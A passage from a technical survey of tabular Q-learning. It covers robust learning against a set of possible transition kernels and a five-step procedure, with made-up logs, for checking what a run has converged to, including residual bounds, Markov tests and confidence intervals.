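The second term is very conservative. In the cash-out example, with 95% confidence and 10,000 visits to every pair, e_T is 0.070 and the second term is 3 × 0.070/0.01 = 21, although no value exceeds 3. A million visits reduce it to 2.5.

Using the learned table gives a smaller bound, for the same reason that the span-based bound works for the error against a single candidate. The second term becomes e_T × span/(2(1 − γ)), where "span" means the span of reward plus discounted next value. Here the span is 2.7, so the term is 0.95 after 10,000 visits. If R_T is negligible, about 100,000 visits to each pair are enough to confirm that cashing out is the robust choice, compared with 72 million under the original bound.

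### What protection costs in the coin game

Sester and Decker tested the choice of ambiguity set in a game with ten coins. The state is the number of heads in the last throw. The player can sit out or bet 1 that the next number will be higher or lower, and loses the bet if the number stays the same. One policy assumed fair coins. Two others each guarded against a second possible probability of heads, 0.6 for one and 0.3 for the other.

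The last two policies guarded against all distributions in a Wasserstein ball around the fair-coin distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. For ten coins with probability of heads p, the distance from fair coins is 10 × |p − 0.5|, so balls of radius 1 and 2 just reach p = 0.6 and p = 0.3, respectively.

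The table gives the exact expected reward per throw for different true probabilities of heads.

| Policy guards against | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (assumes 0.5) | −0.19 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | −0.19 | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| Ball of radius 1 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
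| Ball of radius 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guarding against a probability of 0.6 lowers earnings by 0.05 per throw if the coins are fair and raises them by 0.07 if the probability really is 0.6. The ball of radius 1 includes the same alternative but also many others, so the policy for this ball does not bet after most throws and earns almost nothing in either case. That policy does best at 0.2 and 0.8, which are outside the ball. The policy for the ball of radius 2 never bets.

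The learner worked well in this game. With 2, 5 or 11 candidates between 0.5 and 0.6, the greedy policy after a million updates was correct in every state in all 30 runs, half of which used known kernels. The largest error in the table averaged between 0.07 and 0.09. With estimated kernels, training took 0.27 seconds for 2 candidates and 1.33 seconds for 11.

### Two tests in which the robust learner can lose

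In a second experiment, the player chooses once between a safe reward of 0.10 and a bet that pays 1 or −1. The bet wins with probability 0.60 under one candidate and 0.61 under the other, so the bet's robust value is 0.20 and betting is correct. Sester and Decker compared their algorithm, with step size 1/n, with a planner that averages the results under each candidate and takes the lower average.

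After 20 samples per candidate, the learner lost 0.039 on average through wrong choices and the planner lost 0.062. The planner uses the lower of two noisy averages, which tends to be too low, so it rejected the bet too often. The learner's estimate is never below the planner's on the same samples.

This is an advantage only when betting is correct. When the second candidate's probability of winning was 0.45, the bet's robust value was −0.10, so the safe reward was correct. The learner lost 0.056 on average, and the planner lost 0.016. Even in the first case, the planner's value estimates had a slightly smaller mean squared error, 0.0468 against 0.0484. The experiment therefore shows that the learner leans towards the bet, but it doesn't show that the learner is generally more accurate. With the slower-shrinking step size n^(−0.6), the learner did worse than the planner in the first case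 from 200 samples on.

The third experiment used daily price movements of seven large US stocks. The agent observed the last five movements, up or down, and its current position, then chose to buy, stay out or bet on a fall. Its reward was 1 for a correct direction and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 per unit of change in position. Three candidates each came from a different 250-day stretch of the 2010–2021 data: the one with the most alternation, the one with the strongest rise and the one with the strongest fall. The fourth used all 3,000 training days.

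In three test periods between 2022 and 2025, the robust policy's average daily rewards were −0.0048, −0.0035 and −0.0024. In the first period it beat both the policy trained on all the data, which averaged −0.0346, and buying and holding, which averaged −0.0304. It did worse than both in the later periods, when the all-data policy averaged 0.0566 and 0.0687 and buying and holding averaged 0.0878 and 0.1009. Never trading earns 0, which was better than the robust policy in all three periods. The rewards count only the direction of each movement, not its size, so they are not investment returns.

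### Learning from one reference kernel

Many users have one simulator and suspect that it is slightly wrong. Wang and Zou handle this case with a contamination set. At each step, the next state follows the simulator's unknown kernel with probability 1 − R, and with probability R the adversary chooses it. The worst choice is always the state with the lowest value, whatever the simulator's kernel is. In terms of rewards, the target becomes

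r + γ(1 − R) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) + γR minₓ maxₐ′ Q(x,a′).

The first two terms use the observed transition, and the last uses the lowest-valued state x in the table. The method therefore changes only one line of ordinary Q-learning and needs no extra samples or estimated kernel. It works because the robust target is linear in the simulator's transition probabilities, so a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of the target.

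In the one-state process, suppose fresh draws give data with p = 0.7. The lowest-valued state is the ended process, with value 0. Setting R to 2/7 reduces the effective continuation probability to 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5, and the table converges to the robust value of 1.818. If the data instead came from one draw per episode and a learner that always stays, the set would be centred on the visit-weighted kernel, which has a continuation probability of 0.833. With the same R, the set would then extend down only to 0.595 and exclude p = 0.5.

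Wang and Zou prove that the method converges for any γ below 1 under the usual conditions on visits and step sizes. If μ is the share of steps spent at the least-visited state-action pair, the number of steps needed for an error of ε grows like 1/(μ(1 − γ)⁵ε²), plus a term that depends on how slowly the process mixes. This matches an upper bound for ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor.

Their main experiments are a weak test of this guarantee. In one, the agent crossed a frozen lake with holes in the ice. It sometimes jumped to a random state during training, but not in the test. The robust learner earned more than ordinary Q-learning. However, every kernel in the contamination set around the training kernel includes some of the random jumps, so the test environment is outside the set.

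A closer test used a taxi problem in which the agent sometimes moved to the state with the lowest value. In this test, robust Q-learning earned more reward than a method that trains an opponent alongside the agent.

Wang and Zou's contamination set with share R lies inside the total variation ball of radius R, so the ball's worst case is at least as bad. They wrongly describe the ball as less conservative. With p = 0.7 at the centre and R = 0.2, the lowest p is 0.56 in the contamination set and 0.5 in the ball, which gives robust values of 2.016 and 1.818 respectively.

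Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, earlier allowed more general regions around the simulator's kernel, such as ellipsoids. Their update adds a worst-case correction computed over the region. The region should exclude rows with negative probabilities, but the learner doesn't know the region's centre, so it cannot tell which part to exclude. They therefore use the whole region.

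Let β be the largest L1 distance from a point in the uncut region to the nearest point in the proper region. The absolute values in a row can then sum to as much as 1 + β, so the proof requires γ(1 + β) < 1. The limit can differ from the robust table by up to a fraction γβ/(1 − γ(1 + β)) of that table's largest entry. With γ = 0.9, β must be below 0.111, and β = 0.05 allows an error of up to 82%. With γ = 0.99, β must be below 0.0101.

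The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If the simulator has p = 0.9 and the region extends 0.2 in both directions, β is 0.2 because the upper end is 1.1, which is not a valid probability. The theorem then gives no guarantee for γ = 0.9, but the worst case in the one-state process is the lower end, p = 0.7, which causes no problem.

### Wasserstein balls and average rewards

Contamination lets the adversary send the process to any state, however implausible the jump. With a Wasserstein ball, a long jump uses up more of the adversary's allowed deviation than a short one, which suits problems whose states have a natural distance. *Robust Q-Learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes Under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (Neufeld and Sester, 2023) uses a known identity for the worst expected value over such a ball. The adversary may replace each observed next state with another,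 subject to a penalty of λ per unit of distance, and the algorithm chooses the λ that makes the resulting bound exact.

Choosing λ requires an expectation under the reference kernel, so the algorithm needs that kernel and the reward function as inputs, not just samples. Under the usual conditions, the table converges to the robust Q-table with probability 1. In Neufeld and Sester's version of the coin game, the policy that assumed fair coins won 35,082 over 100,000 rounds when the coins were fair, and the robust policy with radius 0.5 won 9,920. When the probability of heads was 0.3, the policy that assumed fair coins lost 1,567 and the robust policy won 16,491. Neufeld and Sester stress that the choice of radius is extremely important.

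A finite list of distributions can approximate a Wasserstein ball, but the list may be very long. Sester and Decker prove that a grid of distributions gives the right limit as it becomes finer. For the coin game, with 11 states and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the full grid has 184,756 distributions, and the algorithm would need a simulator for each one inside the ball.

Average-reward problems, which have no discounting, need a different approach because adding a constant to every entry in a solution table gives another solution, and the robust operator has no simple contraction property. In *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023) keep the table stable by subtracting a reference value at each update. They prove that this method, which uses samples from a single unknown kernel, converges for contamination sets, Wasserstein balls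 and balls based on three other distances between distributions.

For all of these uncertainty sets except contamination sets, the worst-case value is not linear in the reference kernel, so plugging in observed frequencies gives a biased target. The paper's estimator removes this bias by drawing batches of random size and correcting for the difference between the estimate from each full batch and the estimates from its two halves.

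Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, add a convergence rate. They construct a measure of error that ignores constant shifts and makes the robust operator a contraction. For contamination sets, total variation balls and Wasserstein balls, the number of samples needed for an error of ε then grows like 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The bound also depends on the contraction factor under this measure, which a user cannot easily calculate.

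The result requires every policy to produce an irreducible and aperiodic process under every kernel in the set. This can limit the size of the set. If a process leaves a state with probability 0.1, a total variation ball of radius 0.1 allows the adversary to trap it there. By contrast, a contamination set with R below 1 cannot remove a transition entirely.

| Method | What the user must be able to sample | Ambiguity set | What the paper proves |
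|---|---|---|---|
| Sester and Decker | Every candidate's simulator | Finite list of candidates | Convergence and a computable error bound |
| Wang and Zou | One run under one unknown kernel | Contamination set | Convergence for any γ < 1, with a rate |
| Roy and colleagues | Transitions from one unknown kernel | Ellipsoids and similar regions | Convergence to an approximate answer if γ(1 + β) < 1 |
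| Neufeld and Sester | One run under a reference kernel that is also known | Wasserstein ball | Convergence |
| Wang and colleagues (average reward) | Every state-action pair under one unknown kernel | Contamination set and four kinds of ball | Convergence without a rate |
| Xu and colleagues (average reward) | Every state-action pair under one unknown kernel | Contamination set, total variation or Wasserstein ball | Convergence, with samples growing like 1/ε² |

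All these sets are rectangular, so in each case the adversary may combine rows that would never occur together.

### Is the worst case the right target?

The main objection to worst-case values is that they ignore how plausible each candidate is. If p = 0.9 has a probability of 99%, staying for ever earns 5.229 on average, but the robust learner still cashes out for 3. Adding a candidate can only lower the robust values or leave them unchanged, so one far-fetched candidate can determine the whole policy. In the stock experiment, the robust policy avoids most losses by giving up most gains.

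A related objection is that the analyst chooses the set by hand, and a convergence proof cannot justify that choice. In the stock experiment, the three stress periods depended on the chosen window length and selection rule. Choosing R or the radius of a ball is equally a matter of judgement.

Defenders of robust values can reply that choosing weights also takes judgement, and that a robust value gives a guarantee that an average does not. If the table is exact, its greedy policy has an expected return of at least the robust value under every candidate, even if the candidates alternate in any order. This matters when a system will run only once or a bad outcome is irreversible, because good outcomes elsewhere cannot compensate for it. The coin game also suggests that protection can mean sacrificing little reward when the set contains a few specific alternatives rather than every model within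 a certain distance.

The strength of this reply depends on the application. If one candidate holds throughout and the analyst can justify even rough weights on the candidates, the average or a criterion between the average and the worst case is usually a better target. If the kernel may change unpredictably during use, the robust value is easier to justify.

In either case, the analyst can examine how the decision depends on the set. In the cash-out example, the robust learner stays if the lowest p in the set is above 0.741 and cashes out if it is below. The analyst therefore only needs to determine whether the evidence rules out values below 0.741.

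## Checking what a run has converged to

A flat learning curve is weak evidence that a run has reached the right values. In the one-state process with fresh draws and no cash-out option, a learner that starts at 0 and uses step size 1/n² stops at 1.37 on average, about half the correct 2.703. Other runs reach their theoretical limit, but that limit is the value under a transition kernel that nobody intended. A user who logs every transition and marks where episodes begin can distinguish these cases in five steps.

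This example uses a made-up log. The simulator draws p once per episode, but the user believes it redraws p at every step and so expects entries of 2.89 for staying and 3 for cashing out. The learner cashed out immediately in 100 episodes and stayed until the process ended in another 2,000. The counts equal their expected values, so they contain no sampling noise.

| Steps already survived | Decisions to stay | Process continued | Share |
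|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,060 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 1,060 | 854 | 0.806 |
| 3 or more | 7,540 | 6,686 | 0.887 |
| All | 12,000 | 10,000 | 0.833 |

The final Q-table has 3.98 for staying and 3 for cashing out.

### Step 1: Compute the residual against the pooled kernel

The pooled kernel P̂ gives each next state its share of the logged visits to a pair:

P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a),

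where N counts transitions in the numerator and visits in the denominator. Let T̂ be the Bellman optimality operator with this kernel and the mean logged rewards. The Bellman residual b of the final table Q is the largest absolute entry of T̂Q − Q. The pooled kernel is the right reference because, by Kara and Yüksel's theorem, its long-run limit determines where Q-learning converges, even when draws persist.

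Let Q̂ be the pooled kernel's optimal table and D the largest difference between Q and Q̂. Going from Q to T̂Q changes no entry by more than b, and T̂Q is within γD of Q̂. So D ≤ b + γD, which gives

D ≤ b/(1 − γ).

In the example, T̂ turns 3.98 into 1 + 0.9 × 0.833 × 3.98 = 3.985. The residual is 0.005, so the table is within 0.05 of the pooled kernel's values, and the true distance is 0.02. The run has finished by this measure, although the table's entry for staying is more than 1 above what the user expected.

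The user can compute the residual in one pass through the log, keeping the final table fixed. For each state-action pair, the user averages target minus entry over all visits, then takes the absolute value of that average. In the example, the difference is +0.602 after a continuation and −2.98 after an ending, and the average over visits is 0.005. Taking absolute values before averaging would give 1.0, which measures the randomness of the process, not convergence.

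A small residual can come with a large error. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for the values of a fixed policy with largest residual b, the largest error lies between b/(1 + γ) and b/(1 − γ). The same argument works for optimal values. With γ = 0.99, a residual of 1 could mean an error of 0.5 or of 100. The upper end occurs when every entry is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, because the errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation largely cancel. In the paper's experiments with neural networks, methods that minimised the residual directly reached lower residuals but larger value errors than methods that repeatedly applied the Bellman update. So the user should judge a run by the bound b/(1 − γ) and not rank runs by their residuals.

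The bound also requires data on every pair. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if a relevant pair is missing, a table can have zero residual on all logged pairs and still be wrong by any amount. Suppose the learner in the example had never cashed out, and the entry for cashing out had started at 5. The entry for staying would then settle at 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.75 with zero residual, although the correct entries for the pooled kernel are 4 for staying and 3 for cashing out. A list of pairs with few or no visits should therefore accompany the residual.

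A large residual is probably caused by a short run, step sizes that shrank too fast, or a kernel that drifted. The run with step size 1/n² has a residual of about 0.49. Federated learners can also have a residual that more rounds will not remove. With step size 0.1 and 100 local updates per round, the two-learner example settled at 3.407, with a residual of 0.26 against the mean kernel. Robust learners solve a different equation, so the error bound for finite lists of candidates applies to them instead.

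### Step 2: Compare the pooled kernel with the intended one

The next comparison is between each row of P̂ and the corresponding row of the mean kernel. With k possible next states and n visits, independent samples put the L1 distance above

√(2 ln((2ᵏ − 2)/η)/n)

with probability at most η. This standard inequality holds for a number of visits fixed in advance. To test m pairs at once, the user replaces η with η/m.

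For 12,000 visits, two next states and η = 0.05, the allowance is 0.025. The logged row has 0.833 where the mean kernel has 0.7, an L1 distance of 0.267, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. Even if a row passes this check, the values could be wrong by up to 0.30, the span-based bound for a distance of 0.025. With 100 possible next states, the allowance rises to 0.11.

The allowance is too small when parallel copies of a simulator share each draw. If the 12,000 transitions came from 120 batches of 100, with one draw per batch, the standard error of the continuation share would be 0.019 instead of 0.004.

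Checking the first decision of each episode helps to explain a mismatch. In the example, the process continued after 70.0% of first decisions, so the simulator draws the candidates with the right weights and the excess comes from later visits. If the first decisions had also shown the mismatch, the user would have had reason to suspect wrong weights or a behaviour policy that can see the draw.

### Step 3: Test whether earlier transitions predict the next state

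With fresh draws, nothing before the current state and action helps predict the next state. For a small table, the user can check this by grouping the visits to a state-action pair by what preceded them and applying a chi-squared test to the next-state counts. In the example, the share of continuations rises from 0.700 to 0.887 with the number of steps survived, and the test statistic is 475, against a 5% threshold of 7.8.

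This step can reveal persistence that the pooled kernel doesn't show. Example B, the two-state process whose modes favour either staying or switching, passes step 2 because its pooled kernel equals the mean kernel. But the process stays put 75.6% of the time after staying put on the previous step, and 24.4% of the time after moving.

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) gives a test of the Markov assumption for large or continuous state spaces that does not require a parametric model of the data. The paper applies the test to synthetic data and to a mobile health study. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such tests for choosing a model. If adding a few past observations to the state is enough to make it Markov, the user can add them. If no fixed number is enough, the user needs methods designed for partially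 observed problems.

The test can also fail because a state variable, such as velocity, is missing or because the weights change during the run. Both create the same dependence as simulator draws that persist. Comparing the first and second halves of the log helps identify changing weights. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) connects the test to hidden influences on logged decisions, which must be memoryless for a Markov model of the visible state to hold. If the test fails and the main concern is a hidden factor fixed at the start, the paper advises measuring more variables or using a partially observed model.

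Passing the test doesn't prove that the simulator makes fresh draws either. A simulator that draws one candidate and keeps it permanently also produces Markov data, and only step 2 reveals this, by giving a pooled p of 0.5 or 0.9.

### Step 4: Repeat the run with another behaviour policy

A second made-up log comes from a learner that cashes out with probability 0.5 at every step. Over 13,200 episodes it stays 10,400 times, and the process continues after 7,600 of those stays, a share of 73.1%. As calculated earlier, this exploration rate lowers the entry for staying to 2.973 and makes cashing out the greedy action. With fresh draws, the share would have been near 0.7 in both logs.

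The second policy should change how long episodes last or which states the learner reaches, because a policy with similar visit shares will give a similar table. Comparing the two pooled kernels is more sensitive than comparing greedy actions. Sinha and colleagues found that the limits also depend on the behaviour policy when that policy alternates between two rules.

If collecting new data is impractical, the user can keep only the first few steps of each logged episode, which imitates a policy that stops early. In the first log, keeping only the first step lowers the share from 0.833 to 0.700. An unchanged limit is reassuring but inconclusive, because changing the policy does not always reveal persistent modes. It cannot reveal them in Example B, which has only one action.

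### Step 5: Evaluate the greedy policy in each candidate

The last step is to measure the policy's return directly, without using the learned values. If the user knows the candidate kernels, solving one set of linear equations per candidate gives the exact returns. Otherwise, the user can run the frozen policy in each simulator to estimate them. Under p = 0.9, the return from always staying has a standard deviation of 2.73 per episode, so about 3,000 episodes give a standard error of 0.05.

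In the example, the user would report that the greedy policy, always staying, earns 1.818 or 5.263 depending on the candidate, and 3.541 on average, none of which matches the table's value of 3.98. If the finished system will face a new draw at every step, the user should also evaluate the policy under those conditions, because cashing out is then better than staying.

### Error bars for an averaged table

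A run that passes the first four steps still has sampling noise. Liu (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Asynchronous Averaged Q-Learning*, describes this noise for the average of all the tables in a run, Q̄ = (1/K) Σ Qₖ. After K updates, each to one pair, the distribution of √K(Q̄ − Q*) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

A⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀ, where A = D(I − γP^π*).

D is a diagonal matrix of long-run visit shares, P^π* is the transition matrix between state-action pairs under the optimal policy, and Σ is the long-run covariance of the update noise at the optimal table. The theorem has three main assumptions:

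- The behaviour policy is fixed, and the triples of state, action and next state form an irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain.
- The step size at time k is α(k + b)^(−β), for positive constants α and b and β strictly between 1/2 and 1. This excludes constant steps and steps that shrink like 1/k.
- Near the optimal table, any error due to a change in the greedy policy is at most proportional to the square of the table's error. A unique best action in every state is enough.

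By this result, an approximate 95% interval for each entry is the averaged entry plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the one-state process with fresh draws and no cash-out option, the standard error after n updates is 3.01/√n. After 12,000 updates, the interval is 2.703 ± 0.054.

Persistent draws break the first assumption, because the visible triples no longer form a Markov chain. Applying the formula to the first made-up log anyway gives a standard error of 0.049, whereas treating whole episodes as the independent units gives 0.070. The interval would also be centred near 4.0, which is the wrong value, so its width would measure the estimate's precision but not its error.

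*Gaussian Approximation for Asynchronous Q-learning* (Rubtsov, Samsonov and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to simultaneous intervals for all entries, assuming a unique optimal policy. Users don't know the covariance, so they have to estimate it, either by substituting estimates into the formula or from the variation between batches of iterates. They can also bootstrap the intervals directly. The paper prints I − D(I − γP^π*) where its recursion implies A. In the one-state example, the printed matrix would give 1.77/√n instead of 3.01/√n, making the intervals far too narrow.

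Neither paper guarantees accurate intervals for runs of practical length. Liu's simplified rate requires at least (ρ(1 − γ))⁻¹² updates, where ρ is the visit share of the least-visited pair. With ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 10²⁴ updates. Rubtsov and colleagues bound the error in the probabilities by a constant times log⁴(nd)/n^(1/6), where n is the number of updates and d is the number of pairs. With a million updates and eight pairs, this expression exceeds 6,000 before it is multiplied by the constant, although no probability can be wrong by more than 1. The intervals may work much better than these bounds suggest, but a user should test their coverage on a simulated problem with known values.

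*Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning* (Khamaru, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gives a stopping rule for cases where a simulator can supply independent samples for every state-action pair. The rule is to compute an error estimate from the data each time the sample size doubles, and to stop when the estimate falls below a target. In the paper's simulations of policy evaluation, this took up to about 1,000 times fewer samples than a worst-case calculation. Fresh draws satisfy the sampling assumption, because the samples then all come from the mean kernel, but persistent draws do not.

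### Fluctuation under constant steps

With a constant step size α, the late entries stay scattered, but the scatter fades if the step size shrinks suitably. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* proves that, for small α, the scatter is proportional to √α, and approximately normal if every state has a unique best action. In the one-state process with fresh draws and no cash-out option, its formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.30√α. This is 0.41 for α = 0.1, close to the exact 0.42, and 0.13 for α = 0.01.

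A single table from such a run can fail step 1 because of this scatter alone. At step size 0.1, a typical deviation of 0.42 produces a residual of 0.16 and a bound of 1.6. Averaging the tables from the second half of the run removes most of the scatter, so it is better to compute the residual for that average.

Averaging doesn't remove the bias, which is the difference between the long-run mean and the correct table. The bias is proportional to α when every state has a unique best action. When best actions tie, it is of order √α, provided the next state's value varies after every state-action pair. A near-tie can behave like a tie when the scatter is wider than the gap between the actions' values, as in the cash-out example at step size 0.1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that overestimation is a larger problem in Q-learning than underestimation, whose leading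 error term is smaller by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ), or about 3 for γ = 0.9.

The user can reduce the bias by combining late averages from several step sizes. If q(α) is the average for step size α, then 2q(α) − q(2α) cancels a bias proportional to α. A user who does not know whether there are ties can use three step sizes:

6.83 q(α) − 8.24 q(2α) + 2.41 q(4α).

These rounded weights sum to 1 and cancel terms in both α and √α.

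Zhang and Xie tested the method on two problems with 4 states, 2 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The behaviour policy chose each action half the time, and the actions did not affect the transitions. In one problem, the reward for one action was 0.65 higher than for the other in every state. In the other problem, both actions had the same reward. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with step sizes from 0.05 to 0.40. The two-step combination greatly reduced the long-run error when its weights matched the problem. Weights meant for tied actions could increase the error in the problem without ties, and weights meant for a single best action helped only a little in the tied problem. The three-step combination worked well in both problems.

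The large weights in the combination can amplify noise. If the three averages come from independent runs and are equally noisy, the combination has about 11 times the standard deviation of one average. Updating all three tables from the same transitions should avoid most of this amplification, because the averages then share most of their noise.

In *Online Statistical Inference of Constant Sample-averaged Q-Learning*, Panda, Liu and colleagues (2026) build confidence intervals for Q-learning with a constant step size from how much the running average varied during the run, without estimating the covariance separately. In a 3 × 4 gridworld with noisy rewards, their nominal 95% intervals for ordinary Q-learning contained the correct value 96% of the time after 10,000 iterations. In a supply-demand matching problem, coverage was 99.9%, but the intervals for ordinary Q-learning were still 113.8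 wide after 2,000 iterations.

The paper presents these as intervals for the optimal values, but its main theorem centres them on the steady-state mean, which is biased. In a long enough run, an interval could shrink around that mean and exclude the optimal value. Reducing the step size or correcting the bias first lowers this risk.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
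|---|---|---|
| Flat learning curve, large residual | Steps shrank too fast or the run was too short | Use slower-shrinking steps, or solve the pooled kernel's Bellman equation directly |
| Late entries scatter equally however long the run | Constant step size | Average late tables, then reduce the step size or combine several |
| Residual in a federated run stops falling | Too much local learning between averagings | Reduce the step size or the number of local updates |
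| Small residual, but some pairs have few or no visits | Poor exploration | Collect data on those pairs before using the bound |
| Pooled kernel is off, first decisions are right, the past predicts the next state | Persistent draws and uneven visits | Redraw at every step if that was the intention; otherwise use a method for a fixed unknown candidate |
| Pooled kernel is off, the past predicts nothing | Wrong weights, one permanent draw, or a behaviour policy that sees the draw | Correct the sampler, or hide the draw from the policy |
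| Pooled kernel is right, the past predicts the next state | Persistent draws with balanced visits, or a missing state variable | Add information to the state, and report returns from step 5 instead of table values |
| The two halves of the log give different kernels | Weights changed during the run | Discard the early data, or continue with fixed weights |
| Greedy policy's return varies widely between candidates | The candidates disagree about something that matters to the decision | Choose explicitly between the average, the worst case and a criterion in between |
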